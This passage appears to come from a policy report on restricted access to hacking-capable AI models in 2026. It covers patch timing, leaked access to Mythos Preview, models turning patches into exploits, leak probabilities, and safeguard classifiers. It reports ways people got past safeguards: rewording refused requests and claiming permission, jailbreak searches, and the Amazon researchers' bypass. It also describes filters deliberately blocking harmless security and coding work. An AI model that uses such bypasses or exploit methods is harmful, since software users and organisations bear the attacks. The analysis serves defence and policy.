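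Members keep finding flaws after day 1, and the later they find one, the less time there is to patch it before attackers get their model. If attackers get that model on day *L* and a patch takes 79 days, a flaw must be found by day *L* − 79 for its patch to be ready in time. For half of organisations to have installed the patch by day *L*, the flaw must be found by day *L* − 122.

| Day attackers get an equal open model | Latest discovery for a patch to be ready | Latest discovery for half of organisations to have installed it |
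|---|---|---|
| 120 | Day 41 | None |
| 143, as with GLM-5.3 | Day 64 | Day 21 |
| 210 | Day 131 | Day 88 |

Glasswing's early members had a few extra weeks because they began before the public announcement. If the developer took 14 days to patch instead of 79, members would gain as much time as if an equal open model arrived 65 days later. The table leaves out attackers who work from the patch itself, so it understates the risk in the weeks between a patch and its installation.

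### Whether restriction is already pointless

In June 2026, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments could no longer keep powerful hacking tools away from criminals. The main example was a young man in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, often by giving vague instructions and letting the model work out the rest. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and insisted he had permission.

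Uren thought the same man could now use Qwen 3.6, an open model, on his own computer. Uren therefore argued that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as capable as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, on their desk, and should focus on making systems harder to attack. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, similarly worried that criminals could privately run capable agents at many stages of an attack.

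The Addis Ababa case is good evidence that ordinary break-ins don't need a frontier model. But Project Glasswing was aimed at undiscovered flaws in widely used software. Uren also conceded that open models could not yet run fully automated campaigns on request, and that Kimi K2.5 had been weaker than its closed rivals at finding and exploiting flaws. The months between April and August were useful for finding and fixing undiscovered flaws. Mozilla had fixed hundreds of them in Firefox well before GLM-5.3 appeared, and attackers with a later model can't use those flaws against an updated browser.

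A head start of a few months helps slower organisations much less. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. This supports Papadatos's case against publishing dangerous models, but it also means that a hospital may gain little from a five-month delay unless its suppliers use the time to fix its software. Uren's advice to strengthen ordinary defences suits the hospital better, and a restricted release doesn't prevent anyone from following it.

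Z.ai opposed restricted access for a different reason, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, as Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August. But Z.ai also held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and let selected security partners use the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The serious flaws patched under Glasswing took about two weeks to fix on average, so a delay of that length would leave users no time to install the patches before the weights came out.

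## Unauthorised access and leaked findings during restricted periods

The months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 gave defenders a head start only against attackers who had to wait for a comparable model. Attackers could skip the wait by getting access to Mythos Preview, stealing its weights, or learning about the flaws it had found.

| What leaks | What an attacker can do with it | What the developer can still do |
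|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Look for flaws in any software | Cut off the account, once it notices |
| The weights | Run and modify the model privately, without logs or refusals | Almost nothing |
| Findings | Exploit particular flaws until users install fixes | Help maintainers fix those flaws sooner |

### Outsiders using Mythos Preview in April

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The story was published two weeks later and relied on documents and one unnamed person. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that screenshots and a live demonstration also supported the account. According to Fortune (2026), one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic, and the group also used information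 from an earlier leak involving another company.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

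Bloomberg's unnamed source said the group used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity. Anthropic's logs would be the best way to check this. If it's true, the unauthorised access did little direct harm. But Mythos Preview can build some exploits in a few hours, so criminals with the same access could have built many in two weeks. A search as large as the one that found the OpenBSD flaw would have been harder to hide, since that one took a thousand runs.

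Monitoring for hacking requests might miss unauthorised users who ask only for ordinary help, so a developer also has to check that each user is someone it admitted.

Fortune reported on 23 April, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access. It is unclear when Anthropic cut the group off or what it changed at the vendor. The security requirements Anthropic set for new Glasswing members in June would not prevent access through one of its own vendors, because a contractor can have access to a model without belonging to a member organisation.

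### Whether anyone has copied the weights

The April reports describe people using Mythos Preview, which is very different from having a copy of it. Users of a closed model receive answers to their requests, but never the model's weights. Anthropic's statement about its core systems is somewhat reassuring, because those systems probably include wherever it keeps the weights. However, the statement did not mention weights specifically, and it was the company's early finding about its own security.

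Outsiders have no good way to rule out the theft of a model. Copying the weights leaves the original in place, and an intelligence agency that stole them would have good reason to keep quiet. The theft would become obvious only if somebody published the weights or used them carelessly.

Someone who stole a model's weights would mainly gain time. Barry found that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, so stealing the best closed model's weights might put an attacker about that far ahead of one who waited for an open model. The thief would still need enough computing power to run the model.

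Admitting more members to a programme like Glasswing creates more opportunities for outsiders to get access to the model or steal a list of unfixed flaws. It does not put more copies of the model's weights into circulation, because members use the model through a service. Someone could train another model on its answers, a technique called distillation, but a handful of people would struggle to collect enough answers without attracting attention.

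### How a published fix reveals its flaw

Even if every member keeps its findings secret, a published fix shows attackers which lines were faulty, as in the Calread example. Attackers still have to work out what those lines made possible, which used to take rare expertise.

Anthropic tested how well Mythos Preview could turn software patches into exploits on its own. Given 18 Firefox patches, the model built eight exploits that could run an attacker's code. Given 21 patches for the Windows kernel, it built eight that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the researchers chose flaws that became public after the model's training data ended, so it could not have remembered them. The model produced its first demonstration of a Windows flaw in 31 minutes, and the slowest of the eight full exploits took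 about 5.7 hours.

Keeping the Windows source code private did not prevent the attacks, because Microsoft has to send users the repaired program and AI is getting better at turning finished programs back into readable code. Anthropic also found that its public models could build exploits from patches with their safeguards switched off, though fewer than Mythos Preview could.

Open-source projects have an additional problem, because they often publish a fix in their source code before they ship it to users. Ament and colleagues call this delay the patch gap. During the gap, attackers can study the fix, but even careful users have no update to install.

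### Epoch AI's test on six Firefox releases

Epoch AI published a study on 29 October 2026 that tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap in Firefox. Ament and colleagues wanted to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. For each Firefox release, they gave the model the browser, a few simple tools and only the information that was public on the release date. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* that the researchers told the model to look for fixes that had not yet shipped and then gave it no further help. Each attempt could last up to 48 hours.

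To succeed, the model had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything. An attacker could use such a page to steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep someone logged in to a website. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest success took about 12 hours.

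Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. However, Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including early experiments and building a realistic offline environment. That averages more than $16,000 per release over six releases. An attacker starting from nothing would also have to pay for some of that preparation, but could then attack further releases for much less.

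According to Cornelißen, the published fixes alone were not enough to attack the most recent releases. Those attacks also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which GLM-5.3 found again in every attempt. Mozilla had been using leading models to search Firefox since February, so it had apparently missed this flaw or not yet fixed it. Keeping a finding secret may therefore offer limited protection, because a widely available model may be able to find the same flaw repeatedly.

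Ament and colleagues did not trigger safeguards at any company that provided GLM-5.3, including Z.ai. They had described the task as a security exercise, but any attacker could do the same. The team also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks on Google's Chrome browser, without success. The researchers don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed.

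### Mozilla's changes to its releases

Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October, two days before the study came out. Nobody had shown whether similar attacks would work on the new release, though the researchers expected them to be much harder.

Mozilla was also making broader changes to deal with the patch gap. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) write in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Firefox moved to a faster release cycle in September. Mozilla also restricts access to the details of fixed security bugs until most users have received the update.

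The company's explanation, reported by Antipov (2026) in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, describes signs that GLM-5.3 could use some fixes to exploit flaws that stronger models had found. A weaker model may therefore be able to exploit a flaw it could not have found itself. Defenders' head start on such a flaw can end when the fix becomes public, months before attackers have a model as capable as the one that found it. Early access also produces more fixes for attackers to study. Since February, Mozilla has released more than seven times as many security fixes as in the same period of 2025.

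Firefox now ships updates every week, which still leaves time for an attack. If fixes became public evenly through the week and each one shipped in the next update, about 71% of them would be public for more than two days, the time limit in Epoch AI's test. In practice, many would be public for longer because browsers need several days of testing before a release. Developers could avoid much of this exposure by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, as Ament and colleagues recommend.

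Mozilla has resumed keeping its regression tests private until the patch ships. These tests check that an old bug has not returned, and they can show an attacker how it worked. Mozilla also plans to stagger fixes for different layers of the browser's protection. To take over Firefox, an attacker usually needs one flaw to run code in the process that displays a page and another to escape the sandbox, which limits what that process can reach. Suppose each layer has a public but unshipped fix on three days out of seven. If the timing is random, both layers will be exposed on about 18% of days. Staggering the fixes could reduce that to zero.

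Antipov reports that Mozilla has not set a date for this change and does not want it to slow repairs. The change would help less against an attacker who can find the missing flaw independently, as GLM-5.3 did in Epoch AI's test.

Describing fixes vaguely also offers limited protection. Cornelißen explains that GLM-5.3 recognised Mozilla's security fixes even though Mozilla had presented them as ordinary improvements. This weakens the case for Willy Tarreau's practice of publishing Linux fixes promptly and leaving unneeded details out of the notes. His approach gets fixes to users sooner, but attackers can probably work out what many of them repair.

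*Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November Google found an AI framework designed to turn security patches into exploits. The problem is likely to be worse for products that update more slowly than browsers. Epoch AI's researchers were especially worried about routers and phone operating systems, which can take weeks or months to receive a fix.

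### Publishing hashes of unfixed flaws

When Anthropic finds a flaw, it publishes a cryptographic hash of a description of the flaw, as Carlini and colleagues did in April. This lets it show that it knew about the flaw by a certain date without revealing what the flaw is.

Each entry in Anthropic's public ledger is a hash of one finding's details. Before Anthropic tells a maintainer about a flaw, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. After reporting the flaw, Anthropic adds its status, severity and discovery date. It reveals the affected project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends. Until then, an attacker might learn from the ledger that a serious flaw exists, but not what kind it is or which project it affects.

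A hash hides a document only if the document is hard to guess. Suppose Anthropic hashed only a project's name and one of 100 standard flaw descriptions. With 10,000 projects, there would be a million possible texts, and an ordinary computer could hash them all within seconds and find the match. A detailed technical report is much harder to guess, and adding a long string of random characters to any document makes guessing impractical.

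The dates in the ledger are weaker evidence than the hashes. Anthropic takes the dates from its own records and says they can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. To prove that Anthropic had a document by a certain day, someone needs an independently saved copy of the ledger from that day. Even that copy would not show that Anthropic had told the maintainer about the flaw.

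Someone could publish hashes of many dubious claims and later reveal only those that turned out to be right. Anthropic makes this harder by keeping withdrawn entries in the ledger, marked as withdrawn. But on 2 November the ledger still did not include at least 30,000 candidate flaws.

Hashes could also help investigators trace a leak. If attackers used a flaw in June and a saved hash proved that Anthropic had described it in May, investigators would know that a leak from Anthropic was possible. They would still have to consider independent discovery and other sources, as in Microsoft's inquiry into its security partners.

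### How the risk grows with membership

The earlier calculation for embargoes also applies to a restricted programme. If each of *n* members has the same independent chance *p* of leaking access during the restricted period, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Project Glasswing had about 50 members at first and about 200 after the June expansion. The values of *p* below are invented.

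| Chance that a given member leaks access | Chance of at least one leak, 50 members | Chance of at least one leak, 200 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 63% |
| 1% | 39% | 87% |

If each of the original 50 members had a 1% chance of leaking access, Anthropic would have to lower the average chance to about 0.25% to admit 200 members without increasing the overall risk. Strict security requirements might achieve this for large companies, but they would exclude some of the small organisations that most need help.

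A single careless member can also add more risk of a leak than dozens of careful ones. If 49 members each have a 0.1% chance of leaking and one has a 20% chance, the probability of at least one leak is about 24%, compared with about 5% if all 50 were at 0.1%.

The assumption of independence fails when members share a supplier. In an extreme case, all 50 members might access the model through one supplier with a 1% chance of a breach, and access could leak no other way. Each member would still have a 1% risk, but the chance of any leak would be 1%, instead of 39% if the risks were independent. However, a breach could expose all 50 members' accounts and findings at once. Risks can also be linked between members that share no supplier, because a trick that works against one organisation may work against the next.

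The formula also leaves out the developer's own vendors, where the reported April leak began. If those vendors add an independent 10% chance of a leak and each member has a 0.1% chance, the total risk is 10% with no members, 14% with 50 and 26% with 200.

The chance of at least one leak rises more slowly as a programme grows. If each member has a 1% chance of leaking, going from 50 to 200 members adds about 47 percentage points, while going from 200 to 350 adds only about 10. However, the expected number of leaks keeps rising in proportion to membership, from 2 at 200 members to 3.5 at 350.

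Reducing a programme from 200 members to 150 would still leave a 78% chance of a leak. At that size, a developer can probably do more good by detecting intruders quickly than by cutting membership. Removing an outsider's access after one day instead of 14 would cut their time with the model by about 93%.

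## Fable 5 and Mythos 5: separating hacking skill from coding skill and ending the restricted period

Careful vetting and quick detection can make a programme of 200 members safer, but Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals to need tools like Mythos Preview. Many more people would want such a model only for ordinary programming. To sell it to them, Anthropic needed a way to offer the coding skill while holding back the hacking skill.

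### Why the two skills arrive together

In April, Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its strong coding and reasoning. These skills overlap. Suppose a Calread user complains that invitations with long titles crash the program, and a maintainer asks a model to find out why. The model reads the code, works out what a title of 4,000 characters would do, runs the program to test its guess, and finds the missing length check. An attacker could send the same debugging request and get the same answer. Turning the crash into an exploit takes more specialised knowledge, such as how the program arranges its memory, but much of the work is writing an unusual piece of code and correcting it until it runs.

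In Anthropic's own tests, hacking and coding scores rise together. The figures below come from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which covers later versions of the models in this section. Fable and Mythos are two versions of one model, and the security scores are for versions without the public safeguards. CVE Rediscovery measures how many of 1,829 published vulnerabilities a model can find again (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

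| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | CVE Rediscovery (security) | CyScenarioBench (security) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | 32.4% | 56.3% | 78.3% | 61.7% |
| Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 62.3% | 81.3% | 67.6% |
| Fable 5.2 / Mythos 5.2 | 49.1% | 69.9% | 89.6% | 76.3% |

The models rank in the same order on all four tests. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to everyone, beat the restricted Mythos 5.1 on both security tests once Anthropic switched off Opus 5.5's safeguards. The scores suggest that Anthropic has not separated hacking skill from coding skill inside the models. They don't prove that the two are inseparable, because they cover only three models from one company and better models tend to be better at most things.

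### Where a developer can try to separate them

A developer can intervene in what a model learns from, in the finished model, or in the service through which people use it.

Filtering the training data means leaving out material such as exploit code and explanations of attacks. This should work best for facts that a model can't easily work out. But descriptions of flaws also teach a model to avoid writing them, so a model trained without such material might produce more programs like Calread. The model could also still learn much of what an attacker needs from ordinary code. Mythos Preview became good at attacking software even though Anthropic did not train it specifically to do so.

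A biology test gave a similar result. Anthropic asked several models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Its own models at the level of Mythos Preview or above did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for this. Both cases suggest that a filter would have to remove far more than texts about attacks, but neither tests filtering directly, because the models had presumably read plenty about security and biology.

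A developer can also try to remove hacking skill from a finished model by training it to be worse at attacks and, ideally, no worse at anything else. Anthropic experimented with selectively reducing cyber skills in Claude Opus 4.7, a public model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 could still write one simple exploit in later tests, but this is weak evidence against the method, because the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write it too. Anthropic's next step is more informative, because it based Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the same model with different safeguards, and so was not relying on removal to make the public version safe. It may have shared one model simply to avoid maintaining two, since defenders still needed one with the full skill.

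A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can keep hacking skill separate from coding skill after release only by changing the training data or the model itself, though users can still try to train the missing skill back in.

A filter on requests leaves the skill in the model but is meant to stop attackers from using it. Anthropic uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and can block the main model from responding. A developer can improve a classifier without retraining the main model, so the classifier is much easier to correct after release. But a classifier has to rely mostly on what people write, and the Calread maintainer's question looks exactly like the attacker's.

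When a filter catches a request, the service routes it to a weaker model, so a programmer whose harmless question sets off the filter still gets an answer. This makes a cautious filter less disruptive, but it doesn't protect against attacks that the filter misses.

### The release of 9 June

On 9 June 2026, 63 days after announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with cyber safeguards that combined a filter with routing. It also let existing users of Mythos Preview upgrade to Claude Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, at less than half the price.

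The release made Anthropic much more dependent on its filter. Until then, an attacker who wanted Mythos Preview's skills had to get an account meant for somebody else. From 9 June, anyone could buy access to a model with similar skills, and only the safeguards could stop a customer from getting a working exploit out of it.

When a classifier detects a cybersecurity request it should block, the service sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, and tells the user. In June it did the same with most requests about biology and chemistry. It also diverted suspected attempts at distillation, because a rival could release the distilled model without safeguards. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days by default, which helps it detect attacks split across many innocent-looking requests.

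Anthropic tested the filter in several ways before the release. On a set of hacking tasks, Fable 5 made no progress when the classifiers blocked its answers. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in those tests, so the result shows only that they recognise undisguised hacking. An outside partner then tried harmful requests, both alone and combined with 30 public jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Fable 5 complied with none of them, though each attempt was a single message.

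The harder test was a search for a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for finding one, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. The UK's AISI made progress towards one during brief initial testing.

A thousand hours of testing without success gives only limited reassurance. If testers had the same small chance of success in every hour, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with one universal jailbreak about every 330 hours, or about a week of full-time work for eight people. The true rate may be far lower. Anthropic hoped to make jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them widely, and didn't claim that the filter was unbreakable.

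On 2 June, a week before the release, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed to make Mythos-level skills generally available, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before the launch, but it probably did not solve the problem in seven days. More likely, it released Fable 5 with a cruder filter than it wanted. Anthropic had described the challenge in the 2 June post as making safeguards both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to be strong, but Anthropic admitted that they would also block harmless requests. In a later post about Fable 5's biology filter, Anthropic explained that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

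### What the filter costs

Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both models in response to a US export order. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a stricter filter. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

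Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The service sent those requests to Opus 4.8 too, so programmers doing no security work got the weaker model more often.

The stricter filter has a wide safety margin, which may protect against jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. Anthropic's tests of one known technique can't measure that benefit. Judged only by those tests, the change wasn't worthwhile, because programmers lost some of the model's help while attackers lost a technique that gave them nothing they couldn't get from a free model. Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop clearly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a search for vulnerabilities. To create what it calls a safety margin, Anthropic deliberately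 sets them to stop some requests that are probably harmless too. Someone who finds a minor jailbreak can get help only with these probably harmless requests and needs a better jailbreak to get help with an attack. Anthropic says the Amazon researchers had got no further than this.

Most of the requests a filter stops may be harmless, which is a problem for any filter that looks for something rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 of every million requests are dangerous, and the filter stops 99% of those and 3% of the rest. It would stop 990 dangerous requests and 29,970 harmless ones, so about 97% of the requests it stopped would be harmless.

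At launch, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback to Opus 4.8. The overall rate could be that low even if the filter diverted nearly all security work. For example, if 3% of sessions were about security and the filter diverted 90% of those and 2% of all others, the overall rate would be 4.6%. Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, acknowledged that the company was being deliberately conservative and would divert some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

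Most other users probably lost little. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 with its fallback scored four points above Opus 4.8, the next-best model, on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on a test of scientific work and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to tasks where safeguards intervened. Neither result measures how often July's filter interrupted routine debugging, because the Artificial Analysis comparison dates from Fable 5's original release and the November test used a later filter.

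Anthropic has since made its filters more precise. It described the method for biology: staff rewrote the rules separating permitted from blocked content, asked experts for comments, and used the rules to create new training data. They then retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. Anthropic also adjusted its safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In early testing in November, Fable 5.2 had about 60% fewer cyber blocks than Fable 5.1, Pogorelec reports. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust, which would mean that a large share of the earlier blocks gave little protection.

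In November, Opus 4.8 was still the fallback for blocked cyber requests, as it had been in June, although Anthropic was sending blocked biology requests to the newer Opus 5. By then anyone could download GLM-5.3, a free Chinese model that had come close to Mythos at building exploits. A security worker without special approval might therefore get more help with an exploit from GLM-5.3 than from Anthropic's best public model.

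### From Glasswing to a three-tier programme

Fable 5 ended the restricted period for most coding, but people still needed approval to use the model's full hacking skill. On 21 August, Anthropic then gave more defenders the results of that skill without giving them direct access to Mythos 5.

Customers on Anthropic's enterprise plans could now run Claude Security, its code-scanning product, with Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer selects some code and receives a list of flaws, each with its type, severity, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch. The customer can't ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit, and has to use another model to work on the fix. The company was also working with security companies that wanted to build Mythos 5 into their own products in a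 similar way.

Limiting the model's output has an advantage over filtering requests, because an attacker has no obvious place to type a disguised request. They could try hiding instructions in the code they submit, though Anthropic says it has measures to keep the model to its assigned task. Even without exploits, however, a list of flaws is valuable to an attacker. Claude Security is meant for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source project and present it as their own. An attacker who did this undetected could use a different model, such as GLM-5.3, to build the exploits.

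Anthropic put the $35 million in credits it committed in August into its new Defender Advantage Fund. The fund supports repairs to widely used open-source projects and reusable ways to automate scanning and patching. It also supports attempts to make software resistant to whole classes of attack. For Calread, this could mean rewriting the library in a programming language that automatically checks lengths, which would prevent every flaw of that kind, including undiscovered ones. This would take longer than adding one missing check, but it would still help after attackers got better models.

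On 6 October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given vetted security teams weaker blocking on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models. The merged programme included Mythos 5.1 at every level. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
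| Defense Access | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Also authorised simulated attacks and exploit development | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Also authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 | None |

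Defense Access was the biggest change from Glasswing. An independent researcher with an ordinary paid account can now apply with a photo ID, a description of their work and sometimes a selfie. Red Team applicants have to prove more. A testing firm can point to an official accreditation or to recent credit for a published vulnerability. A smaller firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services, and evidence of recent client work.

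Anthropic also requires controls to limit the damage from stolen access. Applicants for any tier must use a second proof of identity when logging in. They must also replace API keys, the secret codes that let programs use the model, at least every seven days, so that a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December, Defense Access will no longer accept long-lived keys. Organisations in the two higher tiers also need background checks and must use devices they control.

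Anthropic says that existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access and did not need new approval for the current models. It designed this tier for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, and says that most infrastructure operators doing defensive work don't need it. Many Glasswing members had joined to find flaws in their own code, so some may now have more freedom than their work requires.

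None of these changes gave the public unrestricted access to Mythos. The approval requirement began as a temporary restriction on one model, but it has become a standing system that covers later versions. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 in September and then Mythos 5.2 in November, and it allowed only approved users to use either one directly.

### Four possible triggers for ending a restricted period

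Anthropic could have tied the end of the restricted period to a fixed date, tests of its safeguards, the share of flaws fixed, or the arrival of an equally capable open-weight model. The table compares these triggers with what happened. Its figures of 90 days and 50% are illustrations that Anthropic did not adopt.

| Trigger | When it would have ended the period | What Anthropic did around that time |
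|---|---|---|
| 90 days after the Glasswing announcement | 6 July | It had brought Fable 5 back five days earlier, with a stricter filter |
| Safeguards pass tests | 9 June, in Anthropic's own judgement | It released Fable 5 but kept Mythos 5 restricted |
| Maintainers have patched 50% of the open-source flaws reported to them | Not by 2 November, when the share was 12% | It had already opened the three-tier programme |
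| An open-weight model roughly matches Mythos Preview | Around late August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights | It opened the three-tier programme about six weeks later |

A date is the easiest trigger for outsiders to check, and it would also have given Glasswing members a reason to hurry. But if the safeguards aren't ready by a fixed release date, the developer must either break its promise or release an unsafe model. A safer version would set a date by which the developer must either widen access or publish its reasons for waiting.

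Testing the safeguards is closest to what Anthropic announced and did. In April it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but it hoped to offer models of that class once it could block their most dangerous outputs. Anthropic set no pass mark, so outsiders could not tell on 2 June how far the safeguards were from the standard, or check on 9 June whether they had met it. Anthropic chose the tests, judged the results and stood to earn money from the release.

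A stronger commitment would have specified the testers, the number of hours and the kind of jailbreak that would delay the release. Anthropic has since begun drafting part of such a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They propose scoring each jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily others can learn the technique. Anthropic plans to use the scores to decide how quickly to respond after a release, but a developer could also use them to decide whether to release a model at all. However, this trigger can end the restriction only on a model like Fable 5. That model's filter passes its tests by blocking access to the hacking skill, so passing them is no reason to remove the restrictions on Mythos 5.

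The share of flaws fixed comes closest to measuring whether the head start has served its purpose. On 8 October, two days after opening the three-tier programme, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". If Anthropic had required that reduction before widening access, it would not have opened the programme. But admitting more defenders may be one of the best ways to get flaws fixed, so waiting for fixes before widening access could delay them.

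This trigger is also hard to measure, because nobody knows how many flaws remain. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times as large. The survey counted the flaws partners found, but measuring the trigger would require counting the flaws they had repaired.

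A developer could estimate how many flaws a program contains by searching it twice. Suppose the first search finds 100 flaws and the second finds 80, including 60 of the first 100. The second search probably found about 60% of all the flaws, then, which puts the total at about 133. If the maintainers have fixed 90, that is about 68% of them. Two runs of the same model will tend to miss the same flaws, so the real total is probably higher. This matters less if attackers will have a similar model, because they will tend to miss those flaws too.

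A stronger model changes the total again. Brian Grinstead of Mozilla told Anthropic that each round of searching had left Firefox with fewer and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2's search still produced roughly twice the results of Mythos 5.1's. If a developer recalculated the share with every new model, the restricted period might never end. The developer could avoid this by tying the trigger to the flaws that the original model can find.

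The arrival of an equally capable open-weight model is a good reason to end a restriction, since attackers can then get the skill elsewhere. The timing in 2026 partly fits this reason. Anthropic wrote on 29 September that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's had arrived, and it opened the three-tier programme a week later. But on 2 June, well before GLM-5.3 came out, it had already announced plans to give more defenders Mythos-level skills. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) justified the October change by defenders' need for the best tools. Anthropic also kept safeguards on its public models that "block most cyber work". A strict parity rule would have relaxed those safeguards for anything GLM-5.3 could do equally well.

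If a developer waits for parity with open-weight models before admitting defenders, the defenders will have lost their head start. It could instead estimate how far open-weight models lag, admit slower organisations some months before it expects parity, and relax the public filter only once parity arrives. The estimate might be wrong, and the timing would depend partly on the developer's least cautious competitor.

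No developer appears to have published in advance a measurable condition for making this level of hacking skill generally available. Anthropic named a condition but no threshold for meeting it, and in June it gave no timeline for the trusted-access programme that it opened in October. Moonshot announced in advance when it would publish Kimi K3's weights, but it did not make publication depend on whether defenders had fixed any vulnerabilities. Software companies outside these programmes had no date to work towards, and many probably did not know Fable 5 was coming until the day anyone could buy it.

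## OpenAI's wider programme and the commercial stakes of defender-first access

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April 2026, Anthropic was still limiting Mythos Preview, a model with similar hacking skill, to about 50 organisations. OpenAI relied on safeguards to stop the public from using GPT-5.5 for attacks, and relaxed them for people who could show they were defenders.

OpenAI started this programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February, two months before Glasswing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that checking who is asking gives the developer information that a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" doesn't contain.

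On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding its own access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". OpenAI promised to use clear, objective criteria such as identity checks. The post doesn't mention Anthropic, but it describes almost the opposite of Glasswing. Even so, OpenAI offered its new, more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

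### Three levels of access to GPT-5.5

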